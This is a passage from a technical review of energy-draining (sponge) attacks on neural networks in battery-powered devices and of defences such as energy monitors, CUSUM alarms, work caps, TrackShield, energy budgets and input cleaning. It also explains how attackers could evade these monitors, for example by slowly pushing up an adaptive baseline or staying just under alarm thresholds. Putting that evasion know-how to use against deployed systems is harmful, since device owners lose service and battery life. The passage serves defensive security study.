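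A baseline that updates itself can follow seasonal changes, but an attacker can also push it upwards. Suppose that after every inference the monitor moves its baseline towards the new reading by a fraction λ of the difference. If energy use rises steadily by r per inference, the baseline lags behind by about r/λ. An attacker who keeps this lag below the tolerated shift can keep raising energy use until the network reaches its maximum. With λ at 1/86,400, the baseline adapts over about a day. If the monitor tolerates a shift of 0.18 millijoules (2 per cent of the clean mean), the attacker can add 0.18 millijoules every day and reach the full effect of the mask in four and a half days.

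If the baseline took a month to adapt, the same increase would take more than four months, but the monitor would raise more false alarms when the weather or the scene changed. The owner can instead let the baseline adapt quickly and set a fixed limit on how far it may move from its original value. The attacker's total increase can then be no more than that limit plus the tolerated shift.

### How much an attacker can take without an alarm

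An attacker who knows the threshold of the alarm on single inferences can raise the energy of every inference to just below it. The threshold is 14.4 millijoules, or 1.6 times the clean average, so this adds almost 5.4 millijoules per inference, nearly seven times as much as the mask. An owner who also checked the spread of the readings would notice something odd, because a clean device sets off 117 alarms a day and this one would set off none.

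A test on the mean leaves the attacker much less room. If the owner tolerates a rise of t in the average, the attacker can take at most about t per inference over the long run. CUSUM also has an exact limit. Its total is never smaller than the sum of z − k over any unbroken series of readings up to the present. As long as the alarm has not gone off, the energy that n successive inferences have used above nμ must therefore be less than

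(nk + h)σ.

The mask's settings are k = 0.225 and h = 33, which limit undetected drain to 0.40 millijoules per inference plus a one-time allowance of 0.06 joules. This limit holds whether the attacker spreads the drain evenly or concentrates it in bursts, even if the readings are not independent.

The table shows what these limits mean for a battery of 36,000 joules that powers only the gesture network, at one inference a second.

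| Alarm | Highest average without an alarm | Extra energy per day | Battery life |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, for comparison | 8.98 mJ | 0 J | 46.4 days |
| Single inferences, three standard deviations | 14.37 mJ | 466 J | 29.0 days |
| Mean, 10% rise tolerated | 9.88 mJ | 78 J | 42.2 days |
| CUSUM with the settings for the mask | 9.38 mJ | 35 J | 44.4 days |
| Mean, 2% rise tolerated | 9.16 mJ | 16 J | 45.5 days |

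Drift in normal energy use limits how strict the owner's test can be. If normal use varies by 10 per cent over the year and the owner has only one baseline, the test has to tolerate 10 per cent, and all the energy added by the universal mask stays below the alarm. These limits also apply only to energy above the baseline. If a quiet night scene needs 5 millijoules per inference and the baseline is a daily average of 8.98, an attacker can add nearly 4 millijoules per inference at night before the readings reach the average. A separate baseline for the night would close that gap.

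To drain the full amount without triggering the alarm, the attacker has to know the baseline and alarm settings, predict how much energy each input will use, and add exactly the right amount. That requires a version of the per-input attack, which is far too slow for live gestures.

An attacker who has only the universal mask and control of the sensor driver can do little more than switch the mask on and off. Applying it to half of the recordings adds an average of 0.40 millijoules, the long-run limit for CUSUM, but a standard approximation suggests that natural variation between recordings would still set off the alarm after about 20 minutes on average. To stay undetected for about two days, the attacker would have to apply the mask to only 22 per cent of recordings, which would drain only 16 extra joules a day. A lamp in front of the camera gives even less control, unless the attacker can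 switch it remotely.

### Comparing with known inputs and other devices

The owner can measure part of the baseline repeatedly, instead of predicting it, by running a reference input. This is a stored recording that takes a known amount of energy to process on the healthy device. Because the scene is always the same, most of the 20 per cent variation disappears. If repeated runs differ by 3 per cent, the average of nine runs has a standard error of 1 per cent, and a 9 per cent increase in the network's energy use is obvious. One reference run an hour adds less than 0.03 per cent to the number of inferences.

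Reference inputs can reveal that someone altered the model after the first measurement, or before it if the owner has energy figures from a trusted copy. They bypass the sensor, so they can't detect the mask directly, but they can help detect it indirectly. Dividing the energy of live inferences by the energy of reference runs from the same hour cancels effects that change both in proportion, including much of the effect of temperature and battery age. If the ratio rises, the remaining explanations are a change in the scene and an attack on the input.

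Comparing devices can help tell these two apart. A company with a hundred similar cameras in similar places can subtract the median of all their daily averages from each camera's own. Seasonal changes and software updates affect most of the cameras, so they largely cancel out, while the effect of a mask on one camera remains. This can use little radio energy, since each camera has to send only one number a day. Kim and colleagues estimated that even a complete power history of about a kilobyte would fit into a single Wi-Fi packet.

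Comparing a device's energy use with the fleet median fails if the attack reaches most of the fleet at once, for instance through a poisoned model in a software update, because the median then rises too. Testing the update on reference inputs before installing it detects such an attack only if the poisoned model also uses extra energy on those inputs. The comparison also helps little with a device that has no close equivalent, such as a single camera on a reef.

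## Energy budgets and caps on work

A detector has to tell attacks from harmless inputs, and an attacker who learns how it does so can try to craft attacks that it classifies as harmless. A cap on work has no classifier to evade, because it stops a computation at a fixed amount whatever the cause. However, it also cuts off harmless inputs that need more work than it allows. As Gu and colleagues point out in their survey, the operator sets the size of this loss by choosing the cap, and an attacker cannot increase it with more effort. An attacker can still use all the energy up to the cap, or trigger the cap to deprive the device of answers.

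### A cut-off for each inference

Shumailov and colleagues proposed such a limit in the paper that introduced sponge attacks. Before deployment, the owner runs the network on natural inputs, measures the time or energy each one takes, and chooses a cut-off. The device then stops any inference that reaches the cut-off and returns an error message. Shumailov and colleagues expected this to be enough for many devices whose main risk is a drained battery. For a self-driving car, they recommended designing for the worst case and adding a fallback. They did not test the cut-off or suggest how far above normal use it should be.

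The right value depends on how many harmless inputs the owner is willing to lose. The table shows three choices for the gesture network, which uses an average of 8.98 millijoules per inference. It assumes, as before, that ordinary energy use is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 per cent.

| Harmless inferences stopped | Cut-off | Stopped per day at one inference a second | Most an attack can use, relative to the normal mean |
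|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.2 mJ | 864 | ×1.47 |
| 0.1% | 14.5 mJ | 86 | ×1.62 |
| 0.01% | 15.7 mJ | 9 | ×1.74 |

Here, a more generous cut-off that stops one-hundredth as many harmless inferences raises the maximum energy an attacker can drain by only 19 per cent. The increase is larger if normal energy use has a long tail, as in a translator that handles both greetings and legal clauses. Such a device could use a separate cut-off for each input length.

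The saving depends on how far the attack exceeds the cut-off. For the translator that used 8.6 joules on natural text and 239 on a sponge input, a cut-off at 17.2 joules would reduce the attack's energy use from 28 times the normal amount to twice. A cut-off would be nearly useless for an image classifier. In the simulations by Shumailov and colleagues, ResNet-18 used 51.7 millijoules on natural images, with a spread of 0.5, and 53.4 on the strongest attack images. If the spread is a standard deviation, a cut-off three deviations above the mean would stop those attack images after 99.8 per cent of the work, and the device would get no answer.

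A cut-off in joules or seconds must also be based on measurements from the same hardware. Shumailov and colleagues found that energy and response time sometimes differed by a factor of up to 10 between two servers with similar configurations. A cut-off in operations carries over more easily between devices. It can still stop some kinds of input more often than others, because certain kinds of image produced more non-zero activations on every network they tested. An owner who accepts a loss of 1 per cent overall should check that it does not fall mostly on one kind of animal or one gesture.

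### Caps before and after the expensive stage

Many systems already have limits, but not all of these restrict the heavy computation. Ultralytics, which many developers use to run YOLO object detectors, discards candidate boxes with low confidence, sorts the rest and keeps at most 30,000. It then removes duplicates, which is the computationally heavy stage, and reports at most 300 of the remaining boxes.

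The limit of 30,000 is an admission cap, which restricts how much work enters the compute-heavy stage, while the limit of 300 is an emission cap and restricts only the output. Ultralytics also has a run-time limit, after which it skips the remaining images in a batch.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2025), in *Latency NMS Attacks*, tested the emission cap against four attacks that flood a detector with false boxes. (NMS, or non-maximum suppression, means removing duplicate boxes.) Under attack, the detector reported 152 to 300 boxes with a cap of 300, and 6 to 8 with a cap of 10. It reported 5 boxes on normal images with the cap of 10. The two other defences they tested clean the image before it reaches the detector.

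The fall in reported boxes does not show that the detector did less work, because a cap of 10 limits the count however many boxes went through duplicate removal. *Overload* (2023), which describes one of the four attacks, found that the time to remove duplicates depends on how many boxes enter that stage and hardly at all on how many survive it. A program could in principle stop as soon as it had ten boxes to report, so 8,000 candidates would need at most 80,000 comparisons rather than up to 32 million. Ultralytics instead finishes removing duplicates before it discards the boxes above the cap.

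The admission cap of 30,000 boxes is in the right place but too high to take effect. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, YOLOv5 produces at most 25,000 boxes and YOLOv8 at most 8,000. A cap of 1,000 would reduce YOLOv8's worst case from 32 million comparisons to half a million. Gu and colleagues found no published measurement of how such a cap changes processing time under attack.

An emission cap protects the stage that receives the results. A tracker that gets at most ten boxes per frame has less to match, although false tracks can still accumulate over many frames. Monteuuis and colleagues chose ten because that was the largest number of objects in any image in their test set. The street video in the SlowTrack test contains about 30 real objects per frame, so the same cap would discard most of them.

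For a text generator, a limit on the output also limits most of the work, because the network runs once for each output token. It does not limit the work of reading the input. Many output limits are far too high to protect a battery. The survey cites a count of 1,455 public translation models, of which 1,370 allowed 500 to 600 output tokens. If a sentence normally needs 25 tokens, an attack could make the device generate twenty times as many before reaching a limit of 500.

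A run-time limit caps the energy used by every stage it covers, but only indirectly. A stage can use at most the time limit multiplied by the hardware's peak power draw, which may be well above its normal draw. If the limit stops a stage early, the device gets a partial result or none.

### TrackShield: admission caps in an object tracker

TrackShield, which Gu and colleagues published in October 2026, is the best evidence that an admission cap can limit the work of the next stage. It defends an object tracker against SlowTrack, which fills the tracker's memory with false objects. The detector's emission cap of 500 boxes per frame had not stopped SlowTrack, because the tracker remembered lost objects for 30 frames and its list could in theory grow to about 15,000 tracks.

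The tracker in the main test, ByteTrack, compares new detections with existing tracks in three rounds per frame. TrackShield caps the number of tracks and the number of detections that enter each round. To set the six caps, Gu and colleagues ran the tracker on normal video, took the 99th percentile of each count, added a margin of 1 per cent and rounded up. The result was 24 tracks and 20 detections in the first round, 4 and 19 in the second, and 2 and 4 in the third. The tracker therefore compares at most

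24 × 20 + 4 × 19 + 2 × 4 = 564

pairs per frame, however many boxes the detector reports. If there are too many candidates, TrackShield admits the detections with the highest confidence and the tracks with the longest history.

These caps are always on. TrackShield adds an anomaly score that combines six quantities, including the number of tracks, its growth and the share of tracks that find a match. When the score passes a threshold, the tracker may start at most 15 new tracks in that frame. When the score passes the threshold in three of the last five frames, the tracker also deletes tracks that have at least two of three suspicious features: being new, having few matches and having low confidence.

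Gu and colleagues measured the effect on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles. The last column shows how often a whole frame took more than 50 milliseconds to process, including detection.

| Input and defence | Average number of tracks | Tracking time per frame | Frames over 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, no defence | 20.5 | 3.27 ms | 0% |
| Normal, full TrackShield | 20.5 | 4.35 ms | 0% |
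| Attack, no defence | 1,677.7 | 139.90 ms | 100% |
| Attack, anomaly responses only | 365.0 | 44.18 ms | 100% |
| Attack, caps only | 489.7 | 12.62 ms | 79.6% |
| Attack, full TrackShield | 1.8 | 6.27 ms | 0.7% |

The caps alone achieve 95 per cent of the reduction in tracking time. However, most of the tracks they exclude stay in memory and never expire, so the list of tracks kept growing throughout the test. The caps do not limit the work of predicting every track's position and sorting the list, so tracking could become slow again in an attack lasting hours. Deleting the false tracks solves this, but the deletion depends on the anomaly score, which an attacker may be able to fool.

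On normal video, TrackShield adds about a millisecond per frame and lowers tracking accuracy from 57.57 to 56.51 per cent. The tracker missed 147 more of the 12,075 real object positions, and at least one cap cut something on 11.2 per cent of frames. These figures may understate the effect on normal tracking. The accuracy test used a different detection threshold from the timing test and looser caps, allowing 1,986 pairs per frame instead of 564. In both tests, the caps also came from the same video that the tracker then processed, and accuracy could fall further on a busier street. Accuracy is also sensitive to the anomaly threshold. When Gu and colleagues lowered it from 6 to 4, accuracy on normal video fell to 17.43 per cent because the tracker deleted every new track.

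TrackShield keeps the tracker on time under attack but does not restore its accuracy. With the defence, the tracker missed 12,047 of the 12,075 real positions, compared with 8,263 without it, but reported 36 false objects instead of 189,508. A system that receives an almost empty result on time can at least react to it.

The most serious gap appeared with a second tracker, BoT-SORT, which runs a neural network on each detected object to recognise it by its appearance. Tracking normally took 109 milliseconds per frame. The attack raised this to 26.65 seconds, and TrackShield reduced it only to 10.94 seconds, a hundred times longer than normal. The appearance network accounted for about 10.85 seconds of that, because it processes the detections before the caps apply.

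*TrackFlood* (2026) tests an admission cap between the detector and the tracker, where it would also limit the work of an appearance network. The cap brought total processing time under attack back to within 3 per cent of normal. However, according to the survey by Gu and colleagues, with one detector the cap admitted only 42 per cent of the detections in clean video. Without the cap, the attack had slowed processing by 8 to 17 per cent, so the defence probably did more harm than the delay it removed.

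TrackShield's tests also used attack images made for an undefended tracker. An adaptive attacker could not exceed the limit on compared pairs, but could target the appearance network, enlarge the list of tracks or try to keep the anomaly score low. Gu and colleagues tested none of these attacks.

All these results measure time, and the effect on a battery could be different. The published figures imply that the Jetson needed about 39 milliseconds per frame normally and 176 under attack. If a device processes frames continuously, the attack cuts its rate from about 25 frames a second to fewer than 6, but its power draw may hardly change. If a device processes one frame a second and sleeps in between, its energy use could rise by a factor of about 4.5 under attack, or 1.15 with TrackShield, assuming constant power while it is awake. TrackShield could therefore save a lot of energy on the second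 device and almost none on the first.

### What to cap in a spiking or sparse network

A network that saves energy by skipping zeros has no list that a cap could shorten, and because its class scores come from the last layer, a device that stops halfway has no answer. But a cap is less necessary here, because the worst case is not far above normal. Shumailov and colleagues calculated an upper bound on density, the share of values that are non-zero, by working out which activations could be non-zero for any valid image. The bound was 98 per cent for ResNet-18, compared with 87 per cent for natural images, and 81 per cent for DenseNet-161, compared with 75. An owner can therefore plan for the energy the network would use without skipping zeros.

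A spiking network offers more ways to cap work because it has a provisional answer at every time step, namely the class whose output unit has fired most often so far. A designer can limit the number of time steps, the spikes in each layer or the total number of synaptic operations.

**Time steps** are easy to limit but only loosely connected to energy, since an attack can add spikes to each step. The connection can be weak even without an attack. *Brain-Inspired User Positioning for mmWave Beam Management* (2026) trained a network with different numbers of steps to locate users of a radio system. Over part of the range, doubling the steps raised the estimated energy by only 11 per cent, because the network spread about the same number of spikes over more steps. Using 5 steps instead of 20 saved 42 per cent of the energy but raised the positioning error by 6.5 per cent.

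A spiking neural network that will run for only a few steps needs to be trained for that. *Implementation of high-efficiency, lightweight residual spiking neural network processor* (2026) reports that an image classifier reached 91.40 per cent accuracy with four steps and 89.84 per cent with one. But *STI-SNN* (2025) found that an image classifier trained for six steps became unusable when it ran for only one, because most of its layers produced far fewer spikes. A training method that optimises the answer at every step made the network more tolerant of running for fewer steps.

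Some networks stop early when they are confident. In *Enhanced Self-Distillation Framework for Efficient Spiking Neural Network Training* (2025), a network that did this matched the accuracy of six steps using an average of 2.4 steps on an easy image collection and 3.5 on a harder one. An attacker can prevent the early stop by lowering the network's confidence, as DeepSloth does in multi-exit networks, so the device also needs a fixed maximum number of steps. *Online Data Reduction with Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) uses both an early stop and a maximum to separate signals from noise in a particle detector. The network stops when the output unit for either class has fired a set number of times. If it reaches the maximum first, it decides from the proportion of spikes so far. The early stop lowers the rates of correct classification by a few per cent.

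**Spikes per layer** are a closer measure of energy use. If a layer's spikes are capped, the work they cause cannot exceed the cap multiplied by the largest number of outgoing connections from any unit in the layer. It is hard to choose which spikes to drop. Dropping every spike after the limit makes the network ignore the end of the recording, and spikes from an attack can use up the allowance before the real ones arrive. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* suggests penalising high firing rates during training as a future defence, which could lower energy use but would not guarantee a maximum.

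The most direct limit is a cap on **total synaptic operations**. The chip counts the connections that each spike reaches and stops the network when the total passes the allowance. At 23.6 picojoules per operation, an allowance of 13.9 millijoules covers about 589 million operations. The gesture network normally needs 381 million, but the per-input attack raises this to 942 million. If the attack spreads its spikes evenly, the network stops after about 906 of the 1,450 steps and classifies the gesture using only its first 0.9 seconds.

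The published results do not show how often that answer would be right. They do show that the universal mask on the handwritten digits delays the decision by an average of 42 of the 300 steps. A limit that looks harmless on clean recordings could therefore cut off more decisions under attack.

### A daily energy budget

An energy budget starts from how long the battery has to last. If the 36,000-joule battery has to power the gesture network for 30 days and nothing else draws on it, the budget is 1,200 joules a day, or 13.9 millijoules per inference at one inference a second. The device adds up the energy it uses each day and stops running the network when the total reaches 1,200 joules.

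| Input | Energy per inference | Energy needed for 24 hours | Hours of operation per day within the budget | Battery life without a budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8.98 mJ | 776 J | 24 | 46.4 days |
| Universal mask | 9.79 mJ | 846 J | 24 | 42.6 days |
| Per-input attack | 22.22 mJ | 1,920 J | 15 | 18.8 days |

The universal mask goes unnoticed because its extra energy use fits within the budget. This may be acceptable, since the battery still lasts the planned 30 days. The per-input attack uses up each day's energy in 15 hours. The battery still lasts the month, but the device processes no inputs for the other nine hours of each day.

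In this case, the device works for a total of 450 hours with or without the budget. Without it, the device would work around the clock for 18.8 days and then stop. With it, the device works 15 hours a day for 30 days. The budget therefore saves no energy, but the owner has a month to notice the attack, and the device recovers if the attack ends.

The length of the budget period determines when the device goes blind. If a daily budget starts at midnight, the attack blinds the device from three in the afternoon until midnight, and an intruder could plan for that. An hourly budget of 50 joules would last 37.5 minutes under the same attack, leaving the device blind for the other 22.5 minutes of every hour. An hourly budget also leaves less room to use extra energy during a busy hour.

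A token bucket, a method engineers use to limit network traffic, avoids fixed periods. The device's energy allowance grows by 13.9 millijoules every second, and any unused allowance accumulates up to a maximum. The gesture network normally leaves 424 joules unused each day. If the maximum is also 424 joules and the bucket is full when the per-input attack starts, the accumulated allowance lasts about 14 hours. After that, the allowance covers five of every eight inferences. Total use over any number of days cannot exceed 1,200 joules per day plus 424 joules, so the battery lasts at least 29.6 days.

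### Why separate limits do not protect the whole device

Limits on single inferences or stages do not guarantee any particular battery life. If motion triggers the camera, for example, an attacker could cause ten inferences a second, each within its limit.

The same problem arises when several networks share a battery. Suppose a wildlife camera runs three networks that normally use 3 millijoules a second each, and the designer caps each at 6 to allow for busy moments. Together the networks normally use 9 millijoules a second, well within the budget, but the caps add up to 18. An attacker who pushed every network to its cap would empty the battery in 23 days without exceeding any cap. The designer could lower each cap to 4.6 millijoules a second, but then a busy moment for one network would trigger its cap even when the other two were using little energy.

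All stages can draw on one shared energy budget. Before each stage starts, the device reserves the most energy that stage could use, and afterwards it releases whatever was not used. One network can then use 6 millijoules while the others use 3 each, and the device refuses work only when the total would exceed the budget. The device must know each stage's maximum in advance, so admission caps are still useful.

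Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *GateDrain*, study the same problem for a cloud service. Their edge devices classify easy images themselves and send uncertain ones to the cloud. An attack that lowers the local network's confidence raised the share sent to the cloud from 46.3 to 99.9 per cent. If each user may send at most B requests at once and R more per second, one user can send at most B + RW requests in W seconds. An attacker with n accounts can send n(B + RW), so the total is unlimited unless the number of accounts is limited. If all unverified users share an allowance of 20 requests plus 14.95 per second, they can send at most 917 requests in the first minute, however many accounts they open.

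The survey by Gu and colleagues reports that the common limit raised the share of legitimate requests from unverified users that were refused from 2.8 to 52.1 per cent. Those users received the smaller local network's answer instead, which lowered estimated accuracy on normal inputs from 89.7 to 85.5 per cent. On a battery-powered camera, the equivalent risk is that one network under attack uses up the energy that the others need. Guaranteeing each network a small share of the budget prevents this but makes the budget less flexible.

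A common account also misses any energy that is not charged to it, as happened with the appearance network in the TrackShield test. The fuel gauge can reveal such omissions because it measures the entire device. One per cent of the 36,000-joule battery is 360 joules, or about seven hours of use at the budgeted rate, so even a coarse gauge would show within a few days if the device was using much more energy than the account recorded. The survey found no defence that had limited an attack's effect across a whole chain of processing stages.

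## Cleaning or rejecting suspicious inputs

A device that stops an inference at a cap may get no answer from it. Input sanitisation, which filters, transforms or rejects inputs before the network processes them, is meant to save the energy without losing the answer. If a filter removes the attacker's disturbance from a camera frame, the network can process the frame using close to the normal amount of energy. The device can clean every frame the same way, so it does not need to detect the attack first.

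### What each method removes

Each cleaning method relies on some difference between the disturbance and the input's real content, so it also damages real content that looks like a disturbance.

| Method | How it works | What it can remove | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | rounds the strength of the patterns in each small block of the image | faint, fine-grained changes | texture and small details |
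| Reduced bit depth | rounds each pixel to one of fewer brightness levels | changes smaller than the gap between levels | gradual shading |
| Median filter | replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood | single altered pixels | thin lines |
| Random resizing | scales the image by a factor the attacker cannot predict | patterns that need an exact size and position | small objects |
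| Diffusion purifier | adds noise, then uses a trained network to reconstruct a plausible image | disturbances weaker than the added noise | details the network reconstructs wrongly |
| Stuck-pixel filter (event cameras) | ignores pixels that fire far more often than others | a constant pattern on a few pixels | flickering lights, running machines |
| Isolated-event filter (event cameras) | drops events with no recent event nearby | scattered single events | small, distant objects |

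Rounding can also make a disturbance worse. With a bit depth of 5, brightness levels are about 8 apart on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Suppose they are multiples of 8. If an attack changes a pixel from 105 to 107, both values round to 104 and the change disappears. But if it changes a pixel from 107 to 109, the rounded value jumps from 104 to 112, so a change of 2 becomes a change of 8. *David and Goliath* (2024) reports a similar effect in networks that use low-precision numbers internally, where rounding weakens small disturbances but can amplify larger ones. *TriQDef* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2026) reports that such networks also offer little protection against printed patches, which strongly alter a small area.

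Smoothing an input might increase energy use on a chip that skips zeros. Müller and Quiring found that flat images produce more non-zero activations than textured ones, and both median filtering and strong compression make images flatter. An owner should measure activation density on clean images with the filter on and off.

### Results against attackers who ignore the cleaning

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed *DefQ*, which cleans images to counter DeepSloth, the attack that stops multi-exit networks from finishing early. Like JPEG, DefQ divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size. Qiu and colleagues set steps between 20 and 60 based on the differences between clean and attacked images. DeepSloth had changed patterns of medium fineness the most and coarse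 ones only slightly.

DefQ was tested on three networks with 1,000 small images from the CIFAR-10 collection. The table shows the results for the most damaging version of DeepSloth. Each cell gives the values for normal images, attacked images, and attacked images after cleaning, in that order. Efficacy is the score from 0 to 1 for how early the network stops.

| Network | Finished by the third exit | Efficacy | Accuracy |
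|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 55% → 0% → 26% | 0.78 → 0.02 → 0.53 | 84% → 13% → 72% |
| ResNet-56 | 20% → 0% → 7% | 0.56 → 0.00 → 0.44 | 80% → 21% → 69% |
| MobileNet | 53% → 0% → 27% | 0.82 → 0.01 → 0.55 | 78% → 21% → 67% |

Qiu and colleagues also report that more than 85 per cent of the attacked images finished early again after cleaning. That figure is for VGG-16 alone and counts an image as early if it finished within the first 10 of 14 exits. In their proposed system, the edge device runs the network only as far as the third exit and sends the remaining images to a server. The device would send 45 per cent of images in normal use, 100 per cent under attack, and 74 per cent under attack with DefQ. Cleaning would thus prevent slightly less than half of the extra transmissions. It lowers accuracy on normal images by two or three percentage points. Qiu and colleagues ran these tests on a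 desktop-class machine and did not measure energy.

Random resizing restores normal processing time more completely. Schoof, Koffas and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond PhantomSponges*, tested it against a fixed disturbance that floods a YOLOv5 detector with false boxes. The defence multiplies the image's height by a random factor. With factors between 0.65 and 0.8, the largest of the four detectors spent 1.1 milliseconds filtering boxes instead of 11.2, a reduction of 90.18 per cent. Total time per image fell from 28.4 milliseconds to the normal 17.8, so the defence removed the whole delay. This was a reduction of only 37 per cent because the rest of the detector takes the same time with or without the attack. Enlarging the image worked less well and left about 3 milliseconds of box filtering.

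Under attack, the detector found 41.5 per cent of the original objects without resizing and still only 75.8 per cent with it. Part of the remaining loss probably comes from the resizing itself. In two of the tests on smaller detectors, the attack failed, and the detector found 98 to 99 per cent of the original objects without any defence but only 85 and 90 per cent with the same resizing. Schoof and colleagues measured time on desktop graphics cards and did not measure energy.

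*Latency NMS Attacks* tested two image-cleaning defences, JPEG compression and a diffusion purifier. Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that both mitigated the attacks, as did their cap on reported boxes. A lower box count is better evidence of saved work for cleaning than for the cap, because cleaning happens before the detector generates any boxes.

*Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) tests cleaning methods against attacks on systems that map the road around a self-driving car. The attacks were not designed to use extra energy, but the results show how much the choice of method can matter. In one attack, an image generator altered scenes so that the system detected an average of 1.88 false road boundaries in each. JPEG compression removed 0.13 of them, a median filter 0.60 and a diffusion purifier 1.47. When the generator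 instead hid real boundaries, the number detected fell from 8.14 to 3.44, and the purifier raised it only to 4.97. The purifier worked better against ordinary pixel noise, raising the count from 2.28 to 6.99. Purifiers may therefore be less effective against disturbances that look like a natural part of the scene.

### Attackers who know about the cleaning

Rounding disrupts the calculations an attacker uses to find the most effective changes to an input, because a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value. Qiu and colleagues considered this an obstacle to attacking DefQ. They acknowledged that an attacker could approximate the rounding step. They expected more advanced cleaning methods to withstand that too, but did not test this.

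Gu and colleagues did run such a test in *GateDrain*, their study of devices that send uncertain images to the cloud. They tried twelve cleaning settings: three strengths each of JPEG compression, reduced bit depth and added noise, plus a median filter, random resizing, and a combination of reduced bit depth and median filtering. The strongest JPEG compression worked best, but under an attack that ignored the cleaning, the device still sent 85.6 per cent of 1,000 images to the cloud, compared with 99.9 per cent without cleaning and 46.3 per cent without an attack. When the attack took the cleaning into account, the device sent at least 99.8 per cent of images under all twelve settings.

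DefQ is closely related to JPEG, though it was not one of the twelve. At the strength that did best in *GateDrain*, standard JPEG compression rounds brightness patterns in steps of 10 to 121, a range that includes DefQ's 20 to 60, so there is little reason to expect DefQ to work much better.

The experiment favours the attacker in two ways. First, the attack could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels, although half a level was enough to send nearly every image to the cloud without cleaning. Gu and colleagues did not test the cleaning against fainter disturbances, so cleaning might still force an attacker to make more visible changes. Second, the attacker knew the network's weights and computed a new disturbance for every image, which is hard to do on a live camera stream. A fixed disturbance designed to survive the cleaning could be less effective.

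Attacks on zero-skipping have also survived simple cleaning. In 2020, Krithivasan, Sen and Raghunathan found that their attacks on activation sparsity still worked against both input quantisation, which reduces the input's bit depth, and activation thresholding, which sets small activations inside the network to zero.

### Filtering out a fixed mask

The universal mask for spiking networks should be easier to remove because the same mask is added to every input. A monitor of the input distribution could look for this repetition, though *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* leaves such monitoring to future work. The published size of the masks gives some idea of what a monitor could detect.

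The mask for the gesture network flips 30,465 of the 47.5 million positions in a recording, where a position is one pixel, one direction of brightness change and one millisecond. Flipping a position adds an event if there was none and deletes the event if there was one. Suppose each position normally contains an event in 1 per cent of recordings. The mask then raises this to 99 per cent for the positions it flips. A monitor that flagged positions with an event in each of five recordings would find about 95 per cent of the flipped positions and, if the recordings were independent, almost certainly nothing else.

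The monitor needs one bit of memory per position. That is about 6 megabytes for the gestures, which is too much for many microcontrollers, and 22 kilobytes for the spoken digits, which is feasible. The device could then flip the same positions back, which would also restore the events the mask deleted.

This method works only if the mask starts at the same moment in every recording, as it did in the experiments. A compromised sensor driver could time it that way, but a lamp or a damaged pixel would not follow the device's recording schedule. To detect those, the monitor would have to compare each pixel's long-run event rate with its neighbours'. That comparison finds a pixel that fires constantly, but it could miss a mask applied by a driver, because the mask changes fewer than two events per pixel in a 1.5-second recording if the changes are spread evenly over the gesture camera's 16,384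 pixels.

An isolated-event filter suits a scattered mask better. Suppose the filter keeps an event only if one of the eight neighbouring pixels fired in the previous 10 milliseconds. It would remove about 90 per cent of the mask's events if they were spread at random over an otherwise empty scene. For the written digits, it would remove only about half, because the mask's events are closer together in a much smaller image. It would also miss mask events next to real movement, and it could not restore deleted events.

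Both kinds of filter would remove some real signals. A flickering shop sign, a fan or a machine that runs all day produces a steady pattern, just as an attack would. On a street camera, the filter can safely remove the sign, but a sensor that listens for pump faults needs the steady hum that a similar filter for sound would suppress. An isolated-event filter on a wildlife camera could remove a distant bird that covers a single pixel.

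An attacker who knows about the monitor could alternate between several masks. With ten masks, each flipped position would contain an event in about a tenth of recordings. That is still ten times the assumed normal rate, but the monitor would need around a hundred recordings and a counter for each position to detect it. The per-input attack leaves no repeating pattern, and it includes a penalty to keep the number of changes low so that an input monitor is less likely to detect them.

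If the filter runs inside the camera and a compromised driver adds the mask afterwards, the filter never receives the altered data. It should therefore be the last step before the network, out of the driver's reach. DefQ has the same weakness, because it runs in the camera and was designed for settings where no one tampers with images on their way to the network.

### Inputs with nothing to remove

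Some unaltered inputs also take a lot of energy to process. A photograph of the sky can produce as many non-zero activations as an attack image, but it contains no disturbance for a filter to remove. Unaltered inputs can also use a lot of energy in multi-exit networks and on the device in *GateDrain*, which sent nearly half of all ordinary images to the cloud. An attacker who could choose from eight random images would have at least one that the device sends to the cloud 99 per cent of the time. Cleaning also has no effect on a poisoned model, which uses extra energy on ordinary inputs.

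The device could reject such inputs instead. Müller and Quiring's near-uniform images, for example, have pixel values that hardly vary, which takes very little computation to check. Frames like these seldom contain anything worth classifying, so rejecting them could save energy even without an attack. But a camera in fog or darkness would reject most of its frames. A threshold on pixel variation would also miss a picture of a reef that has more contrast but still takes a lot of energy to process, and rejecting every reef picture would make an underwater camera useless.

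### When cleaning saves energy

Cleaning uses energy on every input, attacked or not, so the break-even condition for monitors applies here too. If cleaning one input uses a share m of the energy of a normal inference, and q, d and r again stand for the share of inputs under attack, the share of the extra energy avoided and the energy inflation, cleaning saves energy on average only if

m < q × d × (r − 1).

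A median filter takes little computation. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, an efficient version needs about 2.9 million comparisons, while MobileNetV2 needs about 300 million multiplications. If a comparison and a multiplication use similar amounts of energy, m is about 0.01.

A diffusion purifier runs a large network several times on each image. If it does so ten times, and each run uses as much energy as the network being protected, m is 10. The table shows the share of inputs that would have to be attacked before each method saved energy.

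| Energy inflation | Filter (m = 0.01) that prevents all the extra energy | Filter (m = 0.01) that prevents half | Purifier (m = 10) that prevents all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.03 | 33% | 67% | never saves energy |
| 1.09 | 11% | 22% | never saves energy |
| 1.24 | 4% | 8% | never saves energy |
| 2.6 | 0.6% | 1.3% | never saves energy |

Cleaning can use less energy than this if the device already performs most of the steps. Many cameras already compress their images, and DefQ only changes the compression's step sizes. A filter for an event camera may reduce energy use even when there is no attack, because removing a noise event also prevents the spikes it would have caused.

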